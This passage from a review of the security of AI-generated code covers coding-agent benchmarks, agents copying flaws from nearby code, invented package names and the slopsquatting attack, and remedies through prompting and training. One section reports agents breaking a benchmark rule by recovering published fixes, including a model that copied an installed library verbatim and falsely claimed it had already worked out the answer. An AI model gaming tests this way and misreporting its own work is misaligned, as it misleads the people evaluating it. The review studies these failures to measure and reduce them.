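The scaffold can affect a model's security score as much as a new model generation does. Fable 5 scored about ten points higher on security with Cursor than with Claude Code. Timeouts may explain part of the gap, since *Claude Fable 5 mythos grade hype* (Compagna, 2026) reports a record number of them in the Claude Code runs.

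The shares of working solutions that were secure differed by only 1.4 percentage points between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Haynes thinks this suggests a property of the problem rather than a weakness in one model. That may be right, but the match is weak evidence, because with about 150 working solutions per model, chance alone could easily move the two figures five or six points apart.

Endor Labs has also overstated the results in its publicity. When it launched the leaderboard, the top secure score was 17.3%, which it described as "leaving over 80% of outputs vulnerable" (Endor Labs, 2026). But that 80% includes code that didn't work. After corrections, the same agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, scores 63.1% for working code and 21.8% for code that is also secure, so about 65% of its working code was vulnerable.

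### Agents that already know the repair

The fixes that SusVibes uses are public, so an agent may find them on the machine or online, or the model may reproduce them from its training data. Endor Labs forbids agents from recovering an existing fix by any method, but *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes how it happened anyway.

In a task from Mako, a library for building web pages, Claude Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of the finished library inside the project's folder. It copied the missing function character for character and wrote that the installed copy confirmed what it had already worked out, although the record of its steps contained no earlier draft. In a task from the Plone project, the model reproduced comments from the official fix that appeared nowhere in the request.

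An automated check now flags suspicious solutions, and a language model judges each one. By June 2026 it had confirmed 182 cases. In 137 of them, models had recalled the repair from training, and in most of the others they had looked it up in the project's Git history or on the web. Compagna also found errors in the scoring. One solution for Pillow, an image library, failed its only security test but still passed because the scoring software counted total failures and allowed three. After both corrections, the secure score of Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%.

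Which model ranks first also depends on whether remembered repairs count as successes. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports secure scores both ways. Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3% when remembered repairs count as successes, but trails it by 32.4% to 37.4% when they count as failures.

The second method is harsh on Opus 5, because a model that has memorized a fix might have solved the task without it. It is probably fairest to exclude the tasks whose fixes a model has memorized from that model's score. The published percentages imply that the correction removed 33 working solutions from Opus 5 and 12 from Fable 5.1. Without those tasks, both models score about 40%, so Fable 5.1's lead largely disappears.

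A memorized fix is as useful to a user as any other, but it is available only when someone has already written the same feature, found the flaw and published the fix. The corrected scores are therefore the better guide for new features.

### Veracode's single answers

Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, has the longest-running series of benchmarks. It gives each model 80 short programming tasks in four languages, without reminding it to write secure code. Static analysis software then checks the code, without running it, for one of four types of weakness. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) explains that the tests use raw models, which have no agent's tools and no project to explore.

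The average pass rate was about 55% in 2025 and 56% in July 2026, when the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. The average rose to 62% in October, when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for the highest rate, 73%. Veracode (2026) called this the first meaningful improvement since the series began.

The best score rose by one percentage point in a year, which is less than one task out of 80. Veracode describes 68% as the previous high, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 in October 2025.

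The rise in the average is larger, but the two averages cover different sets of models. Qwen 3.7-Max scored 50% in both the July and October results. Newer models replaced older ones in the sample and did better, so anyone choosing a model today still has better options.

The pass rate depends heavily on the type of weakness. In October it was 87% for cryptography, 84% for SQL injection, 18% for cross-site scripting and 13% for log injection. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to include the attacker's program in a page shown to other visitors, whose browsers then run it. In log injection, an attacker types line breaks and false entries that end up in the site's records.

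Veracode attributes most of the six-point rise to cross-site scripting, but its own figures don't support this very well. *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap*, by Veracode's co-founder Wysopal, gives an earlier rate of 15% for cross-site scripting. A three-point gain on a quarter of the tasks would raise the average by less than one point. The four rates also average about 50%, far below 62%, so they probably include older models as well as October's 18.

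Reasoning before answering seems to help. In July, reasoning models passed 56% of the time and other models 51%. The gap was larger within OpenAI's GPT-5 family, according to TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, written by a Veracode executive. The GPT-5 reasoning models scored 70% or more, while GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason first, scored 52%.

### Is generated code getting safer?

Veracode reported for a year that the security of generated code had stopped improving. During that year, the best secure score on Endor Labs' leaderboard rose from 24% in April to 37.4% in September. Both results can be right because they measure different things.

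Veracode's results differ partly because they average over many models, including small and cheap ones, while a leaderboard draws attention to the best. But Veracode's best score hardly changed either, so averaging doesn't explain the whole difference.

Veracode's choice of weaknesses probably matters more. Models already handle two of the four types well and mostly fail on the other two, cross-site scripting and log injection, so nearly all further gains in the score must come from those two. The score wouldn't change if models became much better at deciding who may read a file. Static analysis may also hide some progress. As von Arx and colleagues point out, it misses real flaws and raises false alarms, and models can't prevent false alarms by writing more secure code.

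An agent can also read the project and learn things that a model working only from the request could hardly know. One League task concerns Home Assistant, which controls household devices. Its error log could contain private information, and the original code let anyone on the network read it. Fable 5.1 read the project for 38 turns before changing anything. It found that files served by a certain shortcut skip the login check, so it used a different method that requires a login. Compagna reports that no other agent on the leaderboard had solved this task securely.

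So the best agents probably have become better at avoiding flaws in large projects. On the League's scoring, 14% of the working code from SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 was secure, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. Progress hasn't been steady, though. Codex's working code was secure less often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the earlier GPT-5.5. In the original SusVibes experiments, Gemini 3 Pro with SWE-agent wrote working code for twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the tasks that all the models solved, 21% of its code was secure across the three scaffolds, compared with 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

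Higher secure scores don't necessarily mean fewer vulnerabilities, either. Fable 5.1 scored nearly twice as high as Fable 5 with Claude Code, but slightly more than half of that gain came from writing more code that worked. Across the 179 tasks, Fable 5 produced 73 features that worked but were vulnerable, and Fable 5.1 produced 89. A developer who read none of the code and accepted whatever passed the functional tests would have ended up with more security holes from Fable 5.1, along with many more working features.

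### Flaws that recur and flaws that have become rare

Some security companies have tested whole applications, which are closer to what people ask agents to build. These companies all sell products or services that address this problem, but their findings are specific enough to be useful.

Theori built 28 applications with coding agents and five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Theori's scanner raised 8,827 alarms, according to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026). Theori merged duplicates and built attacks to confirm the rest, which left 434 flaws. DryRun Security had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each build the same two applications, a family allergy tracker and a racing game. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reports at least one vulnerability in 26 of the agents' 30 pull requests. Secure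 Code Warrior tested 1,760 programs by 16 models and found an average of 15 vulnerabilities per program.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Missing access control | A user changes a number in a web address and sees someone else's record, or deletes data without logging in | All three DryRun agents, in both applications; 11% of flaws in Theori's small applications and 28% in a large one |
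| Exposed secrets | A default key stays in the code, and an attacker uses it to forge a login | Nearly half of Theori's critical flaws |
| No limits on use | Anyone can send endless requests or huge files and overload the service | 21% of Theori's flaws, the largest group |
| Trust in the user's browser | The game accepts whatever score a player's browser sends | All three DryRun agents, in the game |
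| Private data in logs | The program writes sensitive information into its own records | 8,543 cases in Secure Code Warrior's test, about a third of the total |
| Log injection | A user's text creates false entries in the records | Models avoided it in 13% of Veracode's tasks |
| Cross-site scripting | A page runs an attacker's program in a visitor's browser | Rare in Theori's applications; models avoided it in 18% of Veracode's tasks |
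| SQL injection | A user's text becomes part of a database command | Rare in Theori's applications; models avoided it in 84% of Veracode's tasks |

SQL injection, the flaw in the earlier login example, is therefore one of the less likely mistakes for a current agent. The usual fix is a standard one-line change that models readily produce. Access control is harder because the rule differs between applications and has to be enforced everywhere. Theori found that agents usually got the check right on an individual page but left a few gaps among the hundreds of entry points in a large application.

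The results for cross-site scripting appear to conflict. Many modern web frameworks neutralise users' text automatically, so an agent that builds a whole application may get this protection by default. Veracode's short tasks may not include such a framework, and its scanner can't confirm that an attack would work. The flaw still occurs in larger projects. In a SusVibes task from the publishing system Wagtail, an agent wrote code that made a link from any address an editor typed, including one beginning with `javascript:`, which runs a program when someone clicks it.

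Whether a missing limit counts as a weakness is partly a matter of definition. The right number of requests per second depends on the service, and often nobody has written it down. Von Arx and colleagues left this weakness out of their main results because their attacks often exploited the absence of limits that the task had never specified. Theori's largest category therefore probably includes some cases where the agent did not violate the request.

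### Does the flaw belong to the model or the sample?

Most of these benchmarks run each task only once, so they can't show whether a model introduces a given flaw every time or only occasionally. But they contain some indirect evidence that many flaws recur.

Veracode's failure rates for the four types are 13%, 16%, 82% and 87%, which average about 50%. If every task had a 50% failure rate, two independent answers to the same task would both be vulnerable 25% of the time. Averaging the squares of the four rates gives 37% instead, and the true figure is probably higher because tasks of the same type also differ in difficulty. For log injection, which has the 87% rate, three fresh attempts would all be vulnerable about two thirds of the time, so generating the code again is a poor way to get rid of the flaw.

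DryRun's results also suggest that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. All three agents wrote a correct login check for the game's ordinary requests but did not connect it to the live channel that carries the multiplayer game. Every application also contained code to limit the number of requests, but no agent had switched it on. Each agent built each application only once, but three models from three companies are unlikely to have all made such specific omissions by chance, so asking a different company's model to write the same program might not have helped.

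Secure Code Warrior describes the risk as predictable and "not random" because each model produces a characteristic mix of weakness types. But a model can have a characteristic mix even if chance largely determines which of its programs have which weaknesses. For example, a random third of a model's programs could write private data to their logs, and the model's overall profile would look the same every month.

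*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) gave 851 programming-competition problems to three open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder) and asked each for three independent C++ solutions per problem at temperature 1. It compared the resulting 7,223 programs with 1,695 accepted human solutions to the same problems. Sanitizers, which are checks built into a program that report memory errors and arithmetic overflows as it runs, flagged 9.3% of the models' programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. The models' programs still had about twice the odds of a violation after the study adjusted for how many functional tests each program passed.

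The flagged share changed little from one set of solutions to the next, ranging from 8.2% to 8.9% for Gemma, 8.5% to 10.3% for Llama and 9.5% to 10.0% for Qwen. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the higher rate is a stable property of the models.

This is a reasonable conclusion about the overall rate, but it doesn't show that the same problems lead to violations each time. A model's rate could be about as stable if it failed on different problems in each set. About 730 programs per model compiled in each set. If every program had the same independent 9% chance of a violation, the highest and lowest of a model's three rates would typically differ by about 1.8 points. The actual differences were 0.7, 1.8 and 0.5 points. The two smaller differences are weak evidence that some of the same problems recur, but three rates per model are too few to be sure.

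The comparison with human code also needs care, because the human solutions came from people whose programs the competition had accepted. Only 19% of the models' tested programs passed all the available tests, compared with 75% of the human ones. Among programs that passed every test, the sanitizers flagged 14 of the models' 764 (1.8%) and 27 of the 748 written by people (3.6%). This suggests that much of the models' extra risk was in programs that a functional test would have rejected anyway. It doesn't show that the models write safer code, because the problems they solved were probably easier.

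The choice of tool also affects the comparison. One static analyser, cppcheck, flagged 33% to 46% of programs, depending on the model, and 45% of the human ones, mostly for poor style. A third method, which searches mathematically for inputs that break a program, flagged human code slightly more often than the models' code overall. The sanitizers flagged 657 programs and the mathematical search flagged 1,280, but both flagged only 120 of the same programs.

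These are short competition programs written by models well behind today's best, and an overflow in such a program is often a bug that no attacker could exploit. The data may be the most useful part of the study, because the results for every program are public and anyone can count the problems where all three of a model's solutions contain the same violation.

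## Controlled experiments: how flaws get into generated code

Benchmark scores show how often an agent writes flawed code, but not why. To find a cause, researchers keep the task the same, change one other condition, and compare the resulting code.

### Copying from the next file

Sun and colleagues gave agents the same tasks in projects that differed only in how secure the existing code was. One task comes from OpenSC, a set of programs for working with smart cards. The agent has to finish a function that builds the path of a new file on the card. It copies the parent folder's path into a fixed-size block of memory and adds two bytes for the new file's number. If the parent's path already fills the block, the two bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which can crash the program or open it to attack.

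OpenSC already has a function that does the same job for another type of card, MyEID. In the secure version of the project, the MyEID function first checks whether there is room, and stops with an error if there isn't:

`if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)`

In the insecure version, this check is missing.

GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, found the MyEID function in both versions of the project and copied its logic. In the secure version, it copied the check too, and the test attack failed. In the insecure version, it wrote nearly the same lines without the check, and the attack crashed the program. The agent wrote in the secure version that it was applying the MyEID code "verbatim", so its code was safe only because the code it copied was safe, not because it was more careful there.

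The team built 20 such pairs of tasks from five C and C++ projects, and each agent attempted every task five times. The agents were Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. All five wrote secure code less often when the similar code nearby was insecure. The drop averaged 35.4 percentage points and ranged from 25 to 49. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

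A second experiment used 96 tasks in which Opus 5, GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a small web service. The project already contained as many as five finished services that the new one didn't depend on. Compared with an empty project, insecure existing services lowered the share of new services that worked and withstood the attacks by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

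The 3.4-point and 35.4-point differences aren't directly comparable, because the first is between insecure neighbouring code and none, and the second is between insecure and secure neighbouring code. For the web services, the second comparison gives 7.8 points. The effect was probably larger in the C and C++ projects because the agents couldn't complete their tasks without reading the surrounding code.

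The 3.4-point decline is also small for an experiment of this size. Each agent wrote 288 services per condition, so the difference amounts to about ten services, which could easily be chance for any one agent. It is more credible because all three agents showed a decline, and because the decline was larger when the project held five insecure neighbours instead of one.

Neighbours with flaws that couldn't occur in the new service made little difference. This suggests that agents copy particular patterns and don't simply become careless in a messy project.

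The agents' explanations fit this account. In 76.5% of the cases where an agent had written the flaw, it said it had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. An agent's explanation is weak evidence by itself, as with the confession at PocketOS, but the experiment had already shown that changing the nearby code changes the result. When the team asked the agents to look for bugs, they spotted the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so they didn't lack the relevant knowledge. The team asked this only about flawed code, though, so the result doesn't show how often the agents would have reported a bug in sound code.

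### What the copying experiments leave open

The C and C++ tasks did not include a version of the project without similar code. The 35.4-point difference therefore combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones, in unknown proportions.

Sun and colleagues also chose tasks where the agent had similar code to copy. They took 804 known flaws, each fixed by changing a single function, and searched for similar code elsewhere in the same project. They found it for 253, reviewed about 50 of these by hand, and kept 20. The average effect on ordinary tasks should be smaller, because many will have no close match in the project.

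The C and C++ tests were also fairly lenient. Code counted as working if the project compiled, and as secure if one known attack failed. Some of the "secure" programs may have had other flaws or worked incorrectly.

Sun and colleagues warn that copied flaws could become examples for later code and spread through a project. This is plausible, but their experiments cover only one step of this cycle. A full test would have agents add many features in sequence, with and without repairs along the way.

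Rerunning the agent is a poor remedy for flaws copied from existing code, because every run reads the same files. A rerun may produce a secure version, but this remains unlikely until someone repairs the original code. That repair improves every later run, so it is worth making before giving an agent related work.

### Package names that don't exist

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are libraries of ready-made code installed from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes refer to packages that don't exist. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads `@opentelemetry/auto`. OpenTelemetry is a real monitoring project with about 170 packages on npm, but `@opentelemetry/auto` isn't one of them.

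*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. These contained 2.23 million package references, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, were to packages that didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

The team then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The model repeated the invented name in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. For the other 18% or so, it repeated the name in some runs but not others. If each name had had a 50% chance of recurring on each run, only about one in a thousand would have recurred all ten times. Most invented names are therefore either accidents of a single run or errors that the model makes almost every time.

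This is some of the clearest evidence on which errors arise by chance and which recur. Comparing several runs would expose most of the names generated by chance, but not those that recur across runs.

Removing random sampling reduces package hallucination only a little. Spracklen and colleagues found that OpenAI's models invented slightly fewer packages at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, and that the rate rose steeply only above 1. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar result for eight small models writing Python. Greedy decoding, which involves no sampling, lowered the share of invented packages from 24.7% to 19.3%.

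### From an invented name to an attack

When a model invents a package name, the installation normally just fails with an error. The name becomes dangerous if someone registers it. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask a model the same coding question many times, note which nonexistent packages it keeps suggesting, and publish malware under one of those names. If the model then suggests that package to a developer who installs it, the attacker's code runs. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

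The attack depends on a model generating the same made-up name repeatedly, since a name that appears only once will bring the attacker no victims. The most useful names to an attacker are those that appear every time, which could bring a steady supply of victims. A developer is also least likely to catch these names by rerunning a prompt.

Spracklen and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five later models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package references were to packages that didn't exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, was no worse than the rest, unlike earlier open models. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented package.

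Measuring these rates accurately requires careful checking. Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave figures about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted correct import statements as errors. A Python package can have one name on the registry and another in the code, so a correct import can look like a mistake.

All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names. These make up 4.6% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but Churilov's counts imply that they account for about 42% of all invented references. More than half of the 104 differ by a single character from a real package's name. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models at once, although the registries would block some of the names. Churilov ran each prompt once per model, so the study doesn't measure how often a model repeats the same invented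 names.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports more reassuring results. Newer models invented fewer packages, and their errors were mostly names that appeared only once. But it used a narrower set of prompts, so a shared name had fewer chances to appear twice. Churilov's larger sample is better evidence on this point.

An agent can do better than a model that only answers questions, because it can look up a package name or try to install the package and see the error. Churilov didn't test agents with this ability but thinks it could eliminate the problem. In the experiment with small models, supplying retrieved reference material before they answered cut the rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. That is a large improvement, but the remaining errors show that a model may not use better information even when it has it.

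Checking that a package exists isn't enough, because it will exist once an attacker has registered the name. An agent that tries to install it will see a success message and carry on. Checking a package's age, publisher and history is more useful, and requiring approval before an agent adds a new package is safer still.

### How much abuse there has been

In the best-known test of the attack, the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a package with no malware in January 2024 under the name `huggingface-cli`, which models had repeatedly invented. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, according to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Probably fewer people than that installed it on a model's advice, because automated systems also download new packages and people can guess the same plausible name.

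Churilov checked whether people had registered the names that the models invented. A list of the names that all five models had invented became public by mistake in April 2026 and stayed online for six months. In that time, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, and they registered published names at no higher a rate than the others. The comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect, so it doesn't show that publishing such lists is safe.

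One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov identified the malware from registry records, which don't show whether the attacker got the name from a model or whether anyone installed the package. Most of the other 24 were ordinary published packages whose contents Churilov didn't inspect. Researchers sometimes register package names to keep attackers from using them.

The models also suggested at least 23 packages that had contained malware, even though the registries had already removed them. The attack is practical and cheap, and at least one invented package name has carried malware, but there is little evidence of actual victims.

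### Protections nobody asked for

An agent can also write a vulnerable program without copying or inventing anything. People usually describe what a program should do without saying what it should prevent.

TemplateForge, one of the web services in Sun and colleagues' experiment, stores text templates. Its description requires a way to import a template "from a server-side file path". A simple program opens the file at the path the user sends and saves its contents. A functional test sends the path of a real template, receives the template and passes.

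But the description doesn't specify which files are off limits. A user could send the path of the server's password file, and the program would import that too, because it doesn't check that the path leads to a folder meant for templates. Someone writing a functional test from the description would have no reason to test for that check.

*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents handle such unstated requirements. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a much weaker model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on SusVibes tasks for which both had written working code. Qwen, whose code was less secure, was less than half as likely as Sol to plan or test for the hidden risk.

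The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish that planning and testing make code secure. A second comparison avoids that problem by using only GPT-5.6 Sol's 166 working solutions. The secure ones more often contained planning, code and tests aimed at the risk in question. The correlations with passing the security tests were 0.29 for planning, 0.47 for code and 0.20 for tests. The correlation for code is not very informative, since code written to block an attack will tend to block it.

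When Wang and colleagues counted every security test the agent had written or run, relevant or not, they found a slight negative correlation (-0.19) between the number of tests and a secure result. Harder tasks may have prompted more testing, so this doesn't mean that testing does harm. Still, a long list of security checks in an agent's final message is poor evidence that the agent checked the right thing.

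### Does the model already know?

An agent may omit a protection because it cannot write it, or because it did not infer that the task needed it. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, calls the first a capability failure and the second a specification failure. Better instructions can fix only specification failures.

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on short programming tasks. One model read the task and named the weaknesses that might arise. Software then added those names, with standard descriptions and advice, to the request for the model that would write the code.

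A general instruction to write secure code produced safe programs 33.9% of the time on one benchmark. Naming the likely weaknesses raised this to 91.2%, while naming random weaknesses gave only 44.2%, so the relevance of the advice mattered much more than the added emphasis on security. Giving only the names and catalogue numbers of the likely weaknesses, without descriptions or advice, still produced safe programs 88.0% of the time. The models could evidently write most of the protections without further guidance once the prompt identified the relevant weaknesses.

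Naming the type of weakness is much less useful in large projects. When Wang and colleagues prepared hints for their training experiments, they found that the type of weakness alone barely improved security. Hints with concrete attack inputs and the expected safe response helped considerably more. In a short task, "path traversal" practically identifies the line to fix, but in a project with a thousand files, the agent still has to work out which input could reach which file.

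### Changing the instructions

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the request. When Sun and colleagues added a reminder to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, all three agents wrote substantially more web services that both worked and withstood the attacks. In the C and C++ projects, the reminder reduced the copying of flaws but didn't stop it. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was secure rose from 42% to 68% when the nearby code was insecure, and from 91% to 100% when the nearby code was secure.

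Telling agents to be careful with existing code also narrowed the gap between secure and insecure projects, but in the web services it reduced both the harm from bad examples and the benefit of good ones, so the agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general. Telling them to follow the project's style widened the gap, up to 55 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many developers put that instruction in their standing project files for good reasons, and adding a security reminder next to it would be sensible.

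Zhao and colleagues tested more specific hints on SusVibes, using SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. They compared the hints with their ordinary instructions, which already included a general reminder. In one version, the agent first had to pick the relevant weaknesses from a list. In the other, the researchers told it the correct type of weakness.

Neither approach helped much. The share of tasks with working, secure code rose from 11.8% to 14.5% when the agent chose the risk types itself, and to 15.1% when it knew the correct ones. The share with working code, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0% and 55.4%, respectively. When choosing for itself, the agent picked about seven risk types per task, though most tasks had only one, and still often missed the right one.

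Farinha tested a more formal approach: software selects written security requirements from a manual and gives them to the model with the task. The requirements describe what a program of that kind should do and contain no example code. In the main BaxBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 web services with and without the requirements. Among the services that worked, the share that withstood every attack rose from 65% to 86% with the requirements. But fewer services worked, so the number that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18.

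This test is weak because it covered 28 tasks with one attempt at each. In two further runs, a coding agent produced slightly fewer working, secure services with the requirements than without them. Farinha also wrote the manual that supplied the requirements. A separate test on 59 short Python tasks gave stronger evidence that the requirements improve security. With them, 46 programs passed every security test, up from 26 without them. The number that passed both kinds of test rose from 12 to 18, which could be chance.

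In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) found that using either prompting or training to fix insecure code sometimes removed one weakness but introduced another, often through faulty new code for checking users' input. A fix for one weakness therefore needs testing for others.

### Changing the training

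Users have to repeat instructions with every request, and they can't mention a risk they don't know about. Training could make the model look for such risks unprompted.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B on 1,648 examples. Most showed an agent writing secure features, but some showed it identifying the weaknesses a feature is likely to introduce or writing a test that distinguishes a vulnerable version from a repaired one. For comparison, they trained another copy on 1,670 examples of coding alone.

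On new web services, the untrained model wrote working, secure code 18.5% of the time. Training on coding examples alone raised this to 24.1%, and training on the mixture with planning and testing raised it to 32.2%. Neither training set helped with features in existing projects, where the untrained model scored 13.3% and the trained ones scored 10.0% and 12.7%.

The team then continued the training in two ways. The first gave the model 1 point for code that worked and was secure, 0.5 for code that worked but was insecure, and a penalty for code that didn't work. The second gave one copy of the model hints with detailed information about the attack, and trained another copy, which received only the ordinary request, to make token choices more like the first copy's. The hints let the model learn even from tasks where it almost never succeeded by itself.

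On the 78 SusVibes tasks with types of weakness that were absent from the training data, the hint-based version raised the rate of working, secure code from 7.7% to 19.2%, a gain of 11.5 points. The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of known fixes. The rate of working code, whether secure or not, also rose from 20.5% to 38.5%.

### Does security have to cost function?

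The published figures for three of these experiments imply the counts below. The last column shows how many flawed features or services would go live if nobody read the code.

| Experiment and condition | Tasks | Working | Working and secure | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhao and colleagues, general reminder | 186 | 106 | 22 | 84 |
| Zhao and colleagues, agent chooses likely weaknesses | 186 | 93 | 27 | 66 |
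| Zhao and colleagues, correct weakness named | 186 | 103 | 28 | 75 |
| Farinha, no requirements | 28 | 26 | 17 | 9 |
| Farinha, written requirements | 28 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues, before training | 78 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Wang and colleagues, after hint-based training | 78 | 30 | 15 | 15 |

Zhao and colleagues' hints look more useful here than their small effect on secure code suggests. Letting the agent choose the weaknesses removed 18 vulnerable features, but also 13 working ones. That could be a good trade-off for a bank, but perhaps not for someone building a private prototype.

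Some of these changes may be due to chance. In earlier repeated-run experiments, between 12% and 20% of tasks changed outcome between identical runs. If one in six tasks did so on SusVibes, the number of working features would typically shift by five or six between runs. The loss of 13 is therefore probably real, but the loss of three when the agent knew the correct weakness could easily be due to chance, as could the small gains in secure code.

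Every SusVibes task has a human-written version that passes both the functional and the security tests, so no task forces a choice between the two. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent concentrated on security and overlooked ordinary requirements or unusual cases. If so, the agent lost functionality because of its limited ability to handle both at once, and a stronger agent should lose less.

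The failures in Farinha's study differ because most came from code that was stricter than the test expected. The written requirements caused Claude to fail six tasks that it had passed without them, and four of these failed for this reason. One service required a password of at least eight characters, but the test tried to register with `pass1`. Another wouldn't start with the short secret key that the benchmark supplied. Few people would say that either service had lost function. A third service rejected requests with an unexpected extra field, which is safer in some settings but could break a customer's existing software. The remaining two of the six failures were coding errors.

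A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by stating the limits in the request, such as the minimum password length and which extra fields to accept. The functional tests then need to apply the same limits, or an agent will fail them for doing what the developer asked.

In several other experiments, security and function improved together. Sun and colleagues' reminder increased the number of web services that passed both security and functional tests. On another benchmark, 69.6% of programs were both correct and secure with Xu and colleagues' named risks, compared with 49.7% with a general security instruction. Wang and colleagues' hint-based training also raised Qwen's score on SWE-bench Verified, which doesn't test security, from 60.9% to 64.7%.

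But the same training increased the number of working, vulnerable features from 10 to 15, because the model completed many more tasks, even though the proportion of working code that was secure rose from 38% to 50%. The number of vulnerable features also grew between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

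## Field studies: generated code in public repositories and live applications

Field studies examine the generated code that people kept, in public repositories and live applications, whereas benchmarks and experiments use tasks that researchers chose. Developers discard some of what an agent writes and correct some of the rest before publishing it, so these studies measure the combined work of agents and people.

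### Finding code that carries no label

A saved program doesn't record who or what wrote it, so researchers rely on indirect signs, each of which detects code from some tools and developers more often than from others.

The oldest way to find generated code is to search for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". This misses generated code without such comments, and much of what it finds was copied from a chat window by a person rather than written by an agent that edits files by itself.

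Agents often sign their work by naming themselves as co-author in the message attached to each commit, or saved set of changes. Claude Code always leaves a signature, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace, according to Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Counting signed commits will therefore overstate how much Claude Code is used, and how often it is at fault, relative to Copilot.

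Developers can delete an agent's signature from a commit message. Merging can also remove it, because many projects combine all the commits in a pull request into one with a new message. An agent's name can also produce false matches. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) discarded 29 of the 498 security advisories it had linked to agents, because the "Devin" in the commit messages was a person, not the coding agent.

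Some agents open pull requests from their own accounts, which makes the pull requests easy to identify. But developers who run an agent on their own machines often submit the result under their own names.

Software could also recognise AI code by its style, without needing a label. Zhao's team is building such a detector. The danger is false alarms. Suppose 20% of code comes from AI and a detector is right 90% of the time about both kinds. Out of 100 files, it will correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 8, so humans wrote nearly a third of the flagged files. Real code may be harder to classify than this example assumes. When Mao and colleagues compared AI and human code from the same projects on 77 measures, most of the differences were very small.

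### Files that developers labelled themselves

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments crediting one of four AI tools. They collected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, most of them credited to ChatGPT, and checked them with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis program. Of the 7,117 usable files, 861 (12.1%) contained at least one weakness from the CWE catalogue. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python, about 9% for JavaScript and 3% to 7% for TypeScript.

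The study had no human code for comparison, so the 12.1% figure doesn't show whether the AI code was worse. It also counted everything below the comment as AI code. The first flaw typically came 43 lines after the comment, so a person may have written some of the faulty lines.

Mao and colleagues extended the same search to 11 tools and to the end of 2025. They dealt with both problems by removing comments that mentioned a tool for some other reason, then working out which function or file each remaining comment described. They checked a sample by hand and found that 87 of 100 function labels and 98 of 100 file labels were right.

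For each piece of AI code, the study looked for up to two human pieces in the same project and language, of similar length and preferably from the same folder. The human code had to predate the project's first labelled AI code, which makes hidden AI help less likely. The study then compared 36,855 AI functions and other small units with 65,391 human ones, and 7,471 whole AI files with 15,424 human ones.

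CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code, so the AI code's rate was 26% lower. But the two most common types of alert, for values that a program stores and never uses and for code that can never run, have little to do with attackers. These made up 44.6% of the AI alerts and 51.0% of the human ones. Without them, the AI code's rate was about 16% lower.

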